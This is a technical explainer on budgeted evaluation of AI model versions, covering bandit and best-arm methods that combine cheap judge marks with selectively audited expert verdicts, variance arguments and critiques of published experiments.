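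Suppose eight of ten equally weighted advisers recommend version 1 and two recommend version 2. Ignoring the extra probability in step 2, ASB picks version 2 with probability 0.2. If it does, c is 4 for the two advisers that recommended version 2 and −1 for the other eight, so the relevance is 4. If ASB picks version 1, c is 0.25 for its eight supporters and −1 for the other two, so the relevance is 1. A verdict on version 2 counts for more because the learner rarely gets one. If all ten advisers recommend the same version, every c is zero and a verdict can't help the learner choose between the advisers.

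An adviser's evidence from the round is G = c × (corrected estimate − 0.5). Averaged over the choice of version and the audit coin, G equals the true quality of the version the adviser recommended minus the average quality of the versions ASB might have picked. ASB then multiplies the adviser's weight by exp(ηG + η²G²), where η is the learning rate. The squared term compensates the adviser for noise in G and, in the proof, cancels an error that the noise would otherwise leave.

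A single update can be far off. Suppose ASB picked version 2, the predicted verdict is 0.9, the lawyer would fail the answer, and the audit probability is 0.1. Without an audit, the evidence is +1.6 for the two advisers that recommended version 2 and −0.4 for the others, so the weights move in the wrong direction. With an audit, the corrected estimate is 0.9 − 0.9/0.1 = −8.1, and the evidence is −34.4 and +8.6, respectively. Averaged over the random audit decision, the evidence is −2 and +0.5, the same as if the lawyer read every answer.

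ASB makes exactly B audits in every run. It divides the rounds into a few intervals, gives each a share of the remaining budget, and keeps adjusting the audit rate based on the relevance scores so far. If the number of audits left equals the number of rounds left, it audits every remaining round.

The relevance score takes the maximum over all advisers, including those with almost no weight, so it does not fall as one adviser comes to outweigh the others. With the selective rule of Castro and colleagues, by contrast, verdict requests become less frequent as the weight concentrates on one side.

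### Why relevance and uncertainty multiply

Consider the comparison between one adviser and ASB's current mixture of advisers. The audit probability q affects the variance of the evidence only through the term

average of c²τ²/q,

where τ is the typical size of the residual (its root mean square) given everything known once the proxy has arrived. The coefficient c multiplies the corrected estimate, so it enters the variance as a square, and rare audits inflate the squared residual by 1/q, as they do when measuring a single system. By the square-root rule, the term is therefore smallest when q is proportional to |c| × τ.

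If either factor is zero, the lawyer's verdict adds nothing to the comparison, so the factors are multiplied. Adding them would send the lawyer answers that the judge marks erratically, even when every adviser recommended the same version.

Suppose the advisers disagree on half of the questions, with |c| = 1, and agree on the rest. Independently of this, half of the marks leave a typical residual of 0.1 and half leave 0.4. If 2% of all rounds are audited, spreading the audits evenly gives a variance term of 2.13. Auditing only where the advisers disagree lowers it to 1.06, and auditing in proportion to the residual alone lowers it to 1.56. Auditing in proportion to the product of |c| and the residual lowers it to 0.78, about 37% of the value under even auditing.

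ASB approximates this rule. It compares many advisers at once, so it replaces |c| with the relevance score. It then multiplies the provisional probability by the estimated τ and divides by the average τ expected for this question and version. The division keeps the expected number of audits unchanged if the model predicts the proxy's distribution correctly. In their experiments, Lee and Kosorok applied three quarters of this adjustment and kept one quarter of the provisional probability.

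A learner that decides whether to audit before the proxy arrives can use the typical residual for a question and version, but not how the residual varies with the mark. Suppose 90% of marks are clear, with a typical residual of 0.05, and 10% are borderline, with a residual of 0.5. At an overall audit rate of 3%, a learner that has seen the proxy does best to audit 15.8% of the borderline answers and 1.6% of the clear ones. This cuts the variance term by two thirds compared with auditing 3% of both. Lee and Kosorok prove that waiting for the proxy helps exactly when the size of the residual varies with the proxy on rounds that matter to the comparison, so waiting gains nothing if the judge is equally unreliable whatever mark it gives.

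Even without a proxy, an auditor can avoid many audits by skipping inputs whose verdicts cannot affect the result. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) considers a firm that wants to know whether an updated model makes more errors than the old one. When both models give the same output, they are both right or both wrong, so the verdict cannot affect the difference in their error rates. If the models disagree on a share d of inputs, auditing only those inputs reduces the number of verdicts needed by a factor of order 1/d. In tests on replayed data, this method needed a median of 327 verdicts, compared with 2,906 for auditing inputs at random.

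Balachandran's method requires both models to process every input. Its theory also assumes that the loss depends only on a model's output and the correct label, which excludes open-ended answers scored by a judge. ASB runs only the chosen version and compares the advisers' recommendations, so it can detect an irrelevant round even when the answers are open-ended.

### The price of scarce verdicts

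Lee and Kosorok prove that, with high probability, ASB's regret relative to the best adviser is at most of order

√(KT ln N) × (1 + √(T/B)),

apart from further logarithms. The first part is the usual scale for a bandit learner with K arms and N advisers that sees the true result of every choice. The second part is the price of scarce verdicts. For T = 100,000 and B = 3,000, √(T/B) is 5.8 and the whole factor is 6.8. With a verdict on every round the same formula gives a factor of 2, so auditing 3% of the rounds makes the bound about 3.4 times larger.

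When B is much smaller than T, the bound is roughly T√(K ln N / B). The bound for label-efficient prediction without a proxy has the same form but no K, which appears here because each verdict scores only the chosen version. The proxy therefore does not improve the worst-case rate.

No other algorithm can avoid the factor √(T/B) in general. Lee and Kosorok prove this with a proxy that has the same value on every round and so carries no information. The questions fall into M types, and for each type one version may be better than the rest by a small margin Δ. Finding that version takes about K/Δ² verdicts per type. With B verdicts, the learner will miss margins smaller than about √(KM/B), and for each miss it loses Δ on every round of that type. The resulting lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on T and B. A better guarantee would require an assumption about the proxy's quality.

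The theorems show how regret changes with the budget, but their constants hardly narrow down its size in a run like this one. With eight versions and 256 advisers, the short formula gives a regret of about 14,300 over the 100,000 rounds. Restoring the logarithms for a 95% guarantee and setting the unspecified constant to 1 raises the leading term to about 90,000, while a learner that was wrong on every round would lose at most 100,000. The lower bound from the proof is 57.

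### Why the model of the proxy can be wrong

The guarantee holds even without an accurate model of the proxy, the residual, or how often each proxy value occurs. The corrected estimate is unbiased whatever prediction is used as F. An error in the residual model can only cause the lawyer to audit the wrong rounds, and ASB limits that damage by setting a minimum audit probability before the proxy arrives, without using the residual model.

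For a round of average relevance, the minimum audit probability is B/(T ln(8T)), or 0.22% in this example. If the model wrongly rates a kind of answer as safe, the lawyer still reads about one in 450 of those answers. This minimum is 13.6 times lower than the overall audit rate of 3%, which in the worst case multiplies the variance by 13.6 and the regret by 3.7. The increase in regret accounts for one of the logarithms that the short formula leaves out.

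A decent model may not help, even when the method is safe against a bad one. Lee and Kosorok give a condition under which the adjustment made after seeing the proxy is guaranteed to lower the part of the regret bound that depends on the audits. On average over the relevant rounds, the predicted reduction must exceed twice the model's error divided by the minimum audit probability. If that probability is 0.22%, the reduction must exceed about 900 times the error. The adjustment may still help when this condition fails, but experiments would have to show that.

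A guarantee can also hold despite a poor signal when the aim is to catch errors rather than compare versions. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that attaches a confidence score to each decision. The goal is to audit as few decisions as possible while letting at most a share α of the system's errors go unaudited. The paper's simplest rule is to audit every decision whose score is below a threshold, plus a random share γ of the others as spot checks.

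Each error that the expert finds moves the threshold. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, an error found in a spot check raises it by 17 steps, because it represents twenty errors, and an error found below the threshold lowers it by a tenth of a step. These changes balance when about 10% of errors escape. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected escaping share differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where η is now the step size. With η = 0.05 and 4,000 expected errors, the bound is one percentage point.

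The bound holds even if the confidence scores are uninformative, but the rule then needs more audits. To catch 90% of errors, it has to audit about 90% of all decisions. ASB instead fixes the number of audits, so a poor proxy increases its regret.

### An example where waiting changes the rate

So far, seeing the proxy first has only reduced a variance. Lee and Kosorok construct a case where seeing it first changes how regret grows with T, even though the proxy never reveals which version is better.

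There are two versions of the assistant, and all questions look alike beforehand. On most rounds, the lawyer would give the answer 1/2, whichever version wrote it. On a small share v of rounds, she would give the better version 1 and the worse version 0. The proxy is a flag that appears after the answer on exactly those rounds. It appears equally often for both versions, so counting flags does not help to choose between them. The worse version's average verdict is lower by v, so the regret from choosing it once is v.

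Consider first a learner that must decide whether to audit before it sees the flag. Its B audits fall on revealing rounds vB times on average, so the probability that none of them does is at least 1 − vB. Until one does, every verdict has been 0.5 and the learner knows nothing, so it picks the worse version half of the time. Over T rounds its expected regret is at least

(vT/2) × (1 − vB).

This is largest when v = 1/(2B), where it equals T/(8B).

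A learner that sees the flag first can pick versions at random until the first flag, audit that round, and know from a single verdict which version is better. The first flag takes 1/v rounds on average. Half of the choices up to then are wrong, and each wrong choice adds v to the regret, so the expected regret is at most 1/v × 1/2 × v = 1/2, regardless of how many rounds there are.

Of the two factors, relevance is constant here because the two possible advisers, "always version 1" and "always version 2", disagree on every round, so the entire advantage comes from the residual. If the learner predicts 0.5 throughout, the residual is zero on unflagged rounds and 0.5 in size on flagged rounds.

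The result also holds when the lawyer's verdicts on flagged rounds are noisy. If the lawyer prefers the better version on only 75% of those rounds, deciding whether to audit before seeing the flag leads to regret of at least T/(16B), while deciding afterwards keeps regret below a constant as long as B is at least 8 ln T, or 93 audits for 100,000 rounds.

The rates differ greatly, but the amounts can be small. With 100,000 rounds and 3,000 audits, T/(8B) is 4.2, compared with a regret of 0.5 for the learner that waits. Only one round in 6,000 is revealing, so a learner that never audited would lose 8.3 on average. With 100 audits, T/(8B) is 125. The learner that waits is designed for this problem and audits every flagged round, while ASB has only its general guarantee.

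Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, found a similar separation for a monitor meant to raise an alarm when a model's error rate increases. If it audits every hundredth round, a change just after an audit goes unobserved for 99 rounds. Cao proves that under any schedule based only on past verdicts, the worst-case wait is at least about this long, in addition to the time needed to collect evidence. If the harmful change also alters the model's inputs, which are visible without an audit, unusual inputs can trigger intensive auditing and remove most of the wait.

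Such a trigger can also waste audits, because inputs may change harmlessly. In Cao's study of a model that predicts income from US census data, inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts. The model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. After harmless shifts, the input trigger requested almost every verdict. Its budget limited audits only under the original conditions, whereas ASB's limit of B always holds.

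### Simulated tests

Lee and Kosorok first tested ASB on simulated problems with 8 arms, 256 advisers, 100,000 rounds and exactly 3,000 audits. One adviser always chose the best arm, and the others all agreed with it on the same two thirds of the rounds. The residual was small (0.014) on 90% of rounds and large (0.22) on the other 10%. The proxy indicated whether a round's residual was small or large, but not which arm was better.

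In 64 simulated environments, ASB had substantially lower regret than four alternatives with the same budget. The first chose audits by decision relevance without using the proxy, the second used the estimated residual but not relevance, and the third used neither. The fourth audited the first 3,000 rounds and none afterwards, so about 2,000 of its audits were of rounds on which all the advisers agreed.

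Auditing early can be a reasonable plan. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, analysed learners with a hard limit on verdicts and no proxy. They found that requesting a verdict whenever possible does surprisingly well if chance alone determines the questions and results. But if there is any adversarial element, regret can grow in proportion to T. ASB itself starts by auditing everything in these experiments, which by its formula uses at least 709 of the 3,000 audits.

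A second test compared learners that knew the exact size of the residual and differed only in whether they could use the current proxy. When the proxy carried no information about the residual, their regret was the same. The learner that waited for the proxy did better when the proxy was informative, and its advantage grew as the proxy became more informative. If the proxy identifies large residuals perfectly and the predicted verdict is otherwise exact, the variance formula implies that the part that depends on audits falls by 76%, as long as no audit probability reaches 1.

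In a third test, Lee and Kosorok kept the proxy's average informativeness fixed but moved the information between rounds on which the advisers agreed and rounds on which they disagreed. Regret was lower when the proxy was more informative on the rounds with disagreement. This confirms that a proxy's average informativeness is not enough to predict how much it will help a learner.

These problems suit ASB well because two thirds of their rounds are irrelevant and a tenth contain nearly all the uncertainty. They show that each factor can matter, but not how often both matter in practice.

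### A test on video recommendations

The second set of experiments used real viewing data from *KuaiRec* (2022). According to *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026), the densest part of this data set records how 1,411 users of the short-video platform Kuaishou responded to 3,327 videos, with 99.6% of the user-video combinations filled in. Lee and Kosorok could therefore calculate what every possible recommendation would have achieved.

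On each of 22,417 rounds, the learner recommended one of five videos to a user. The proxy was whether the user played it for more than seven seconds. The verdict was the share of the video's length that the user watched, capped at 1. Five of the nine advisers always chose the video in a fixed position on the list, and the other four were trained recommendation models.

This proxy leaves more uncertainty about some videos than others. If a user plays a ten-second video for more than seven seconds, the verdict must lie between 0.7 and 1. For a one-minute video, it could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1. If the user stops within seven seconds, the verdict is much more certain for the longer video.

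ASB was compared with the variant that used only decision relevance, at budgets from 2% to 24% of the rounds, or about 450 to 5,380 verdicts. ASB's advantage was clearest at budgets of 4% to 8%, where it had lower regret and a better final mixture of advisers. At some other budgets, it had lower regret but the final mixtures were about equally good, so it had learned faster without ending up with better recommendations.

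With a budget of 2%, the initial stretch of full auditing used 346 audits, 77% of the total. That left only about 100 audits to choose using the proxy, compared with about 550 at a budget of 4%. At the top of the budget range, both learners received so many audits that choosing them carefully made little difference.

This experiment tests only the adjustment for residual uncertainty, since both learners used relevance. It also gave ASB an advantage, because Lee and Kosorok fitted the models of the verdict, the residual and the proxy beforehand on separate KuaiRec data, then left them unchanged. A firm that starts without verdicts would have to learn these models from the same small number of audits. The residual model only had to be moderately good, as its predicted residual sizes had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual sizes. The reported error bars cover the randomness of the algorithm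 on this one table of users and videos, not the variation between groups of users.

### Where the algorithm does not apply

ASB chooses from a finite list of advisers, and the firm must specify both the list and T in advance. For arms whose quality is a linear function of d known features, Lee and Kosorok give a separate algorithm that doesn't need such a list. Its regret is of order d√T × √(T/B), so having fewer verdicts still increases regret.

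Like the selective rule of Castro and colleagues, ASB can miss mistakes that all the advisers share. When the advisers all recommend the same version, both the relevance and the minimum audit probability are zero, so the lawyer sees the answer only during periods of full auditing. Estimating the assistant's overall quality therefore requires a separate random sample.

Lee and Kosorok also assume that an audit leaves future questions and results unchanged. If the lawyer reports a mistake and the developers repair that version, the audit has changed the quality of an arm. The audit's value then includes the repair, which is not in the variance formula, and earlier verdicts no longer describe the version in use.

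Finally, each verdict must arrive before the next round. The proxy can arrive after the answer, but ASB updates its weights with the corrected estimate before it handles the next question. If a lawyer took a week to give a verdict while the assistant answered 3,000 more questions, ASB would be choosing both versions and audits with old weights.

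## Choosing the best of several systems with a biased judge and selective audits

ASB keeps choosing between versions for as long as customers use the assistant. A firm may prefer to choose once, before launch, by testing the versions on sample questions. A bad answer then harms nobody, so regret doesn't matter. The firm wants to identify the best version, with a small chance of error, for as little money as possible.

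Ao and colleagues study this problem, known as *best-arm identification*. In each round, the firm chooses one of K arms, draws a case at random, and pays 1 unit (one cent in their example) for the judge's mark on the arm's output. After seeing the mark, it can pay another 20 units for a verdict. Marks and verdicts are numbers from 0 to 1. The firm may stop after any round, but with probability at least 1 − δ it must name the arm with the highest average verdict. Unlike a firm that uses MF-UCB, it doesn't know any limit on the judge's bias, which may differ between arms.

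### Marks alone cannot identify the winner

Suppose a judge scores half of each version's answers 1 and the other half 0. The lawyer's verdicts on the same answers are as follows.

| | Verdict if the mark is 0 | Verdict if the mark is 1 | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger version | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Weaker version | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The firm has two versions and does not know which is stronger. Either way, the marks of both versions look like tosses of a fair coin, so any rule based on marks picks version 1 with the same probability p in both cases. If version 1 is stronger, the rule errs with probability 1 − p. If version 2 is stronger, it errs with probability p. These probabilities sum to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Collecting more marks, dividing them differently between the versions or stopping at another time does not change this. Ao and colleagues use this example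 to prove that no procedure without audits can guarantee an error rate below 50%.

The judge is excellent by the usual measures, since its marks correlate perfectly with the verdicts within each version. But it underrates the stronger version by 0.1 and overrates the weaker by 0.1, which exactly hides the 0.2 difference between them. If the firm knew that these were the only two possibilities, one verdict on an answer from either version would show which was true.

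A stronger bias can reverse the ranking, as in the first section. In a simulation where the bias differed between arms, a rule that used only marks selected the best arm in 0% of runs.

### Plain averages of suspicious cases stay wrong

Audits alone do not solve the problem either. A firm will naturally send the lawyer more of the answers that the judge is unsure about, so a plain average of her verdicts can be biased. Suppose the judge is unsure of 200 out of 1,000 answers and sure of the other 800. Half of the 200 are good, as are 90% of the 800. The firm audits each answer the judge is unsure of with probability 0.5, and each of the others with probability 0.05. On average, the lawyer reads the following answers.

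| | Answers | Good answers | Audits | Good among audited | Weight per audit | Weighted good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge unsure | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Judge sure | 800 | 720 | 40 | 36 | 20 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 | 140 | 86 | | 820 |

The plain average of the verdicts is 86/140, or 0.61, although the true quality is 0.82. The average is too low because unsure cases make up a fifth of the answers but more than two thirds of the audits. Weighting each verdict by one over its audit probability gives 820 good answers out of 1,000, which matches the true quality.

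More audits do not correct the plain average. If the firm doubles both probabilities, the lawyer reads 280 answers and the average is still 0.61. In general, the plain average converges to the average of qY divided by the average of q, which is correct only if the audit probability is uncorrelated with the verdict.

This error can also reverse a comparison. In an example that Ao and colleagues construct, both arms' marks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the firm audits every output with a mark above 0.5 and a small share of the rest. Arm 1's verdict always equals its mark, so its true quality is 0.5. Arm 2's verdict is 1 for marks up to 0.5 and 1 minus the mark for higher marks, so its true quality is 0.625. If the firm audits 10% of the low marks, the plain averages of the audited verdicts converge to 0.70 for arm 1 and 0.32 for arm 2, and the firm becomes increasingly confident in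 the worse arm.

Weighting removes the bias, but a bad audit plan still makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the firm predicts a verdict of 0.5 for every unsure answer and 0.9 for every sure one, and uses these predictions in the corrected estimate. With the audit probabilities above, the standard error for the 1,000 answers is 0.038. Auditing a random 14% would take the same number of audits on average and reduce the standard error to 0.027. The typical residuals are 0.5 for unsure answers and 0.3 for sure ones, so by the square-root rule the audit probabilities should be in the ratio 5 to 3. The firm used 10 to 1. A ratio like that may seem reasonable for catching bad answers, but it can be far too skewed for measuring quality.

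### PP-LUCB

The algorithm that Ao and colleagues propose is called PP-LUCB, for Prediction-Powered Lower and Upper Confidence Bound. It needs an error probability δ, an average audit rate, and a minimum audit probability, written q_min here. After testing each arm once, it repeats these steps:

1. For each arm, it averages the corrected estimates from all rounds on that arm and calculates a confidence interval around the result.
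2. It takes the arm with the highest corrected mean as the *leader*. Among the others, the arm with the highest upper bound is the *challenger*.
3. If the leader's lower bound is above the upper bound of every other arm, it stops and names the leader.
4. Otherwise it tests the leader and the challenger on one new case each and obtains the judge's marks.
5. For each of the two outputs, it predicts the size of the residual from the case and the mark, and sets the audit probability in proportion to it, but never below q_min or above 1.
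6. It tosses the coins, buys the verdicts that they call for, and updates its predictions of the residuals.

Suppose three versions have corrected means of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.60, with intervals that extend 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08 to either side. The leader's lower bound is 0.75. The second version's upper bound is 0.80, so it is the challenger and testing continues. The third version's upper bound is 0.68, so it gets no more rounds unless that changes. If the first two intervals later shrink to 0.025 on either side, the leader's lower bound of 0.775 exceeds the challenger's upper bound of 0.765, and the algorithm stops.

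Ordinary 95% intervals would too often mislead a firm that checks them after every step, for the same reason that Li's monitors could not use an ordinary significance test. PP-LUCB instead uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with the required probability. After n rounds on an arm, the interval for its average mark extends to either side by

1.7 × √( v × [ln ln(2v) + 0.72 ln(5.2/α)] ) / n,

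with v = n/4 and α = δ/(2K). The same formula with v = n/q_min² covers the average residual, because one weighted residual can be as large as 1/q_min. PP-LUCB adds the two widths. The double logarithm is the price of unlimited checking, and it grows very slowly.

PP-LUCB rarely errs because, with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true quality stays inside its interval at all times. If the algorithm then stops, the leader's lower bound is above every other arm's upper bound, so the leader has the highest true quality. This argument holds for any audit rule that respects the minimum and does not depend on the verdict. As with ASB, poor predictions of the residuals waste audits but don't affect the guarantee.

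*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a related method and tests whether its intervals stay valid when the judges get worse. The tests made the judges more generous, raised the correlation between their errors from about 0.16 to 0.82, and made all of them fail together on about 8% of the cases. The intervals stayed valid each time because their validity comes from the random audits. The method also needed fewer human labels than the alternatives tested.

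The guarantee in the March 2026 version of PP-LUCB covered whether the algorithm's answer was correct, but not whether it would ever reach one. In a version dated November 2026, Ao and colleagues added extra tests of every arm after steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. With these tests, the algorithm eventually stops with probability 1 if one arm is strictly best.

### How long "eventually" can be

The published intervals are very wide. With three arms, δ = 0.05 and a minimum audit probability of 0.1, the interval for the residual after 200 rounds on one arm extends about 3.2 to either side. True quality lies between 0 and 1, so this interval excludes no possible value. Under the formula, separating two versions whose qualities differ by 0.17 takes roughly 330,000 rounds on each.

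Most of this width comes from caution about the residual. The formula uses only the largest possible value of a weighted residual, so it allows for a variance of 1/q_min², or 100. In the first section's legal example, the judge disagreed with the lawyer on 14% of the answers. With that disagreement rate and an audit rate of 10%, the weighted residual has a variance of only about 1.4. An interval based on that variance would need about 8,000 rounds per version. Ao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is conservative and that one based on the observed variance could be much tighter.

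In the November version's test with four configurations, the intervals of Ao and colleagues contained the true values in all 1,000 runs, but no run had stopped after 2,000 rounds. A firm with a normal testing budget would run out of money before the procedure stopped. It could still name the current leader, but without the guarantee.

### What the cost bounds show

For the March version, Ao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected cost of PP-LUCB. Leaving out constants and very slowly growing factors, it is the sum over all inferior arms of

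ln(K/δ)/Δ² × (1/4 + 1/q_min²) × (c_F + c_Y q̄),

where Δ is the arm's distance from the best, c_F and c_Y are the prices of a mark and a verdict, and q̄ is the average share of rounds audited. Halving the distance quadruples the cost. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises it by about 40% for three arms.

The middle factor shows how much uncertainty the proof allows for on each round, and the last is the average price of a round. With 10% audits and q_min = 0.1, their product is 100.25 × 3, or about 300. If the firm audits every round, the product is 1.25 × 21, or about 26. Judged by the bound alone, selective auditing looks more than ten times as expensive, so the bound does not prove that it saves money.

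Their lower bound applies to every procedure that meets the error requirement. Such a procedure must collect enough evidence to rule out every world in which some other arm is best. Each round provides the information in the mark and, with probability q, the further information in the verdict. The minimum cost of collecting this evidence grows in proportion to ln(1/δ) as δ approaches zero.

In a simple case the bound can be written out. Let marks have a standard deviation of σ_F and residuals one of σ_R, independent of each other and roughly normal. A round with audit probability q then costs c_F + c_Y q and contributes a variance of σ_F² + σ_R²/q. The product of the two is smallest at

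q = √(c_F/c_Y) × σ_R/σ_F,

and the cost for each inferior arm is at least

(2 ln(1/δ)/Δ²) × (√c_F σ_F + √c_Y σ_R)².

With prices of 1 and 20, σ_F = 0.4 and σ_R = 0.1, the best audit rate is 5.6%, and the squared term is 0.72. Auditing every round would give 0.17 × 21 = 3.57, five times as much. If σ_R is also 0.4, the best rate rises to 22% and the saving shrinks to 29%. A good judge can therefore reduce the cost considerably, but the spread of the residual adds to the cost under any procedure.

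The upper and lower bounds on the cost depend on Δ and δ in the same way but differ greatly in size. For two versions that differ by 0.1, with δ = 0.05, the lower bound in the example with the good judge is about 430 units. The upper bound at a 10% audit rate is about 111,000 units, if its unspecified constant is 1. Ao and colleagues also describe an algorithm that repeatedly estimates the best division of rounds and audits and then follows it. Its cost matches the lower bound in the limit of very small δ, which is little guide to its cost in a test at the 5% level.

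### Verdicts that arrive late

The firm can keep testing while it waits for the lawyer's verdicts. Averaging only the verdicts received so far could give a biased result, for example if bad answers take longer to review and their verdicts arrive last.

PP-LUCB avoids this by widening the interval to cover the largest error that outstanding verdicts could cause. Until a verdict arrives, the algorithm sets the weighted residual for that round to zero. The missing value is at most 1/q_min in absolute value, so P outstanding verdicts among n rounds on an arm can shift the corrected mean by at most P/(q_min n). The algorithm extends the interval by that amount on both sides. With 30 outstanding verdicts and q_min = 0.1, the extension is 0.15 at 2,000 rounds and 0.015 at 20,000.

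The wider interval contains the true quality whenever the interval without delay would have. It therefore remains valid under any pattern of delays, including delays that depend on the verdict. The firm must still record the audit probability when it requests the audit, because the weight depends on the probability at that time. If the number of outstanding verdicts stays bounded, the added width shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the rest of the interval.

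Late verdicts postpone the decision by at most the longest possible delay. Suppose two runs have the same arms, cases and audit requests, but verdicts arrive immediately in the first and take up to 300 rounds in the second. If the first run could stop after round 5,000, then by round 5,300 the second will have received every verdict requested in the first 5,000 rounds. The firm can then reconstruct the intervals as they would have stood at round 5,000 and name the same winner.

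When delays have no fixed limit, Ao and colleagues give a version of the bound that holds with high probability. It assumes that the delay does not depend on the verdict, given what the firm knew when it requested the audit. If delays follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 2.3 rounds and the test lasts at most 300 rounds, the extra wait is at most 24 rounds with 95% probability.

They also conclude that delay leaves the cost unchanged, which is true for a given list of requests because a late verdict costs as much as a prompt one. But a firm that keeps testing while it waits also pays for the extra rounds. At an average of 3 units a round, a wait of 3,000 rounds adds 9,000 units. In a real test, late verdicts would also change which arms lead and challenge, so the two runs would diverge.

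The analysis takes the delays as given, although a firm can cause them by requesting too many audits. In the November version, Ao and colleagues simulated a review queue and found that congestion delayed audits and left less evidence for choosing a system. With a fixed number of lawyers, a higher audit rate can postpone the decision.

The March version tested late verdicts on two language models with accuracies of about 1.00 and 0.07. In 60 runs, with delays of up to 50 rounds, the algorithm always chose the better model, and the median delay to the decision was between 0 and 3 rounds. The intervals contained the true values in 95% to 100% of runs, against a target of 90%. Hardly any method would choose wrongly with an accuracy gap of 0.93, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of delay when the models' accuracies are close.

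### Savings with different baselines

In the best-known result from the March version, PP-LUCB had at most 200 rounds to find the best of three combinations of a language model and a prompt for assigning priorities to customer support tickets. With audits on 10% of the rounds, it chose correctly in all 40 runs. Ao and colleagues report that audit costs fell by about 90%.

That figure compares a 10% audit rate with auditing every round, so it follows directly from the chosen rate. It does not show how many audits a simpler method would have needed for the same accuracy. The task was also easier than it sounds. All three configurations assigned priorities with an accuracy of about 0.85. Their final scores (0.852, 0.682 and 0.284) differed because the score penalized long responses, and a firm can measure length without a judge or an expert.

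Ao and colleagues attribute the correct choices to intervals that stopped overlapping within the 200 rounds. The published formula does not support this, since an audit rate of 10% implies a minimum audit rate no higher than 0.1, and the intervals would then extend more than 3 to either side. Either the runs used narrower intervals or they selected the leading arm when the rounds ran out. The result shows that the corrected means were accurate enough to rank three well-separated arms, but not that the stopping rule works in 200 rounds.

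The algorithm did less well when the choice was harder. On MT-Bench, a collection of conversations with human preferences, it identified GPT-4 as the best of six models in 32% of 40 runs, compared with 17% for guessing. Another test compared six configurations, each combining a routing policy, a prompt and a model. The two best were tied, about 0.015 ahead of the next. The algorithm chose one of these two in 75% of runs at an audit rate of 6%, and in 85% at a rate of 50%. The average run lasted the full 500 rounds at every audit rate, so the guarantee did not cover the algorithm's choices.

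Two other comparisons test targeted auditing against auditing at a constant rate. In the first, which used simulations with four arms, the square-root rule lowered the total cost by 48% to 50%. With a gap of 0.1 between the best two arms, for example, the average cost fell from 1,552 to 809 units. In the second, an adaptive rule cost only about 10% less than a fixed rate for the same target confidence.

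The difference probably comes from how unevenly the residuals were spread and how well the mark indicated where they were large. In the simulations with the large saving, each verdict was 0 or 1, and the mark was the verdict plus 0.1 and a little noise, cut off at 0 and 1. A mark near 1 practically always meant a good output, and a mark near 0 a bad one. For the best arm, about 60% of marks equalled the verdict exactly, so auditing those outputs could correct nothing. According to the variance formula, the square-root rule can cut the audit-dependent part of this arm's variance by up to 75%.

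The comparison with the 10% saving addressed a different problem, because its bias differed between arms. A third simulation shows that the gain is limited when residual variances differ only moderately. Half of the cases had a residual variance of 0.25 and half had 0.05, so the rule audits the noisier half 2.24 times as often. The formula predicts a reduction of only 13% in the part of the variance that depends on audits. The measured cost saving was 21.2% when the rule was given the two variances and 7.8% when it had to estimate them. The first figure is higher than the formula suggests, perhaps by chance.

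In theory, a constant audit rate can be worse than the best rule by a factor of up to 1/q̄, which is ten at an audit rate of 10%. That happens when nearly all of the judge's errors fall in a small group that the firm can recognise and audit completely. If the judge is equally unreliable everywhere, varying the audit rate saves nothing. A firm therefore cannot assume that the percentage saving from someone else's experiment will apply to its own case.

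The published stopping rule also does not support the savings of 48% to 50%. Its intervals depend only on the number of rounds and the minimum audit probability, so they do not narrow when the firm places its audits better. At that audit rate, 1,552 units cover only about 500 rounds, far too few for those intervals to separate four arms. The main text of the November version no longer includes this comparison, the 40 correct choices or the upper bound on PP-LUCB's cost.

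### One label for several systems

The November version adds another way to reduce the number of audits. PP-LUCB tests one arm on each case, and an audit gives a verdict only on that arm's output. In some tasks, an expert can instead supply the correct answer, which the firm can use to score every arm. For example, if a lawyer determines that a customer's question concerns a lease, the firm can check which of ten routing programs classified it correctly.

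Ao and colleagues calculate the saving for two arms when the marks carry no information and the verdicts are independent. The cost of collecting the necessary evidence is proportional to 2(c_F + c_Y) if each arm needs its own verdict, and to 2c_F + c_Y if they share one. With c_F = 1 and c_Y = 20, these come to 42 and 22.

The new algorithm chooses which arms to test together and, after seeing the outputs and marks, whether to buy the label. It needs a finite list of candidate probability models that includes the true one. In simulations with three arms and correlated outcomes, it cost 2,287 units on average, compared with 5,176 for a version that tested one arm at a time. With independent outcomes, the gap was smaller, with average costs of 4,585 and 5,145. Always testing all three arms cost slightly less than the algorithm in both cases, because the algorithm is optimal only as δ approaches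 zero.

In a test on real data that did not need a list of models, two language models, each with two prompts, classified 385 customer questions from the banking data set BANKING77. All four configurations gave the same answer to 338 of the questions, so the comparison can skip those, as in Balachandran's method. Random sampling from all the questions needed an average of 222 labels to find a configuration within one percentage point of the best. Sampling only from the 47 questions where the configurations disagreed needed 28, and using their confidence scores to choose among those 47 needed 24. Most of the saving came from skipping the 338 questions.

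A shared label works only if it is equally valid for every output. For open-ended legal advice, the firm would still have to pay the lawyer to judge each answer separately, because her opinion of one written answer can't be used to score another, and her preference between two answers can't be used to rank a third.

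## When the expert's verdict comes late

PP-LUCB tests versions before launch, so it can wait for late verdicts, but ASB needs each verdict before the next question. Many firms fit neither case because their assistant keeps answering customers while the lawyer's verdicts are a week, or 3,000 questions, behind.

### Labelling a random share of live decisions

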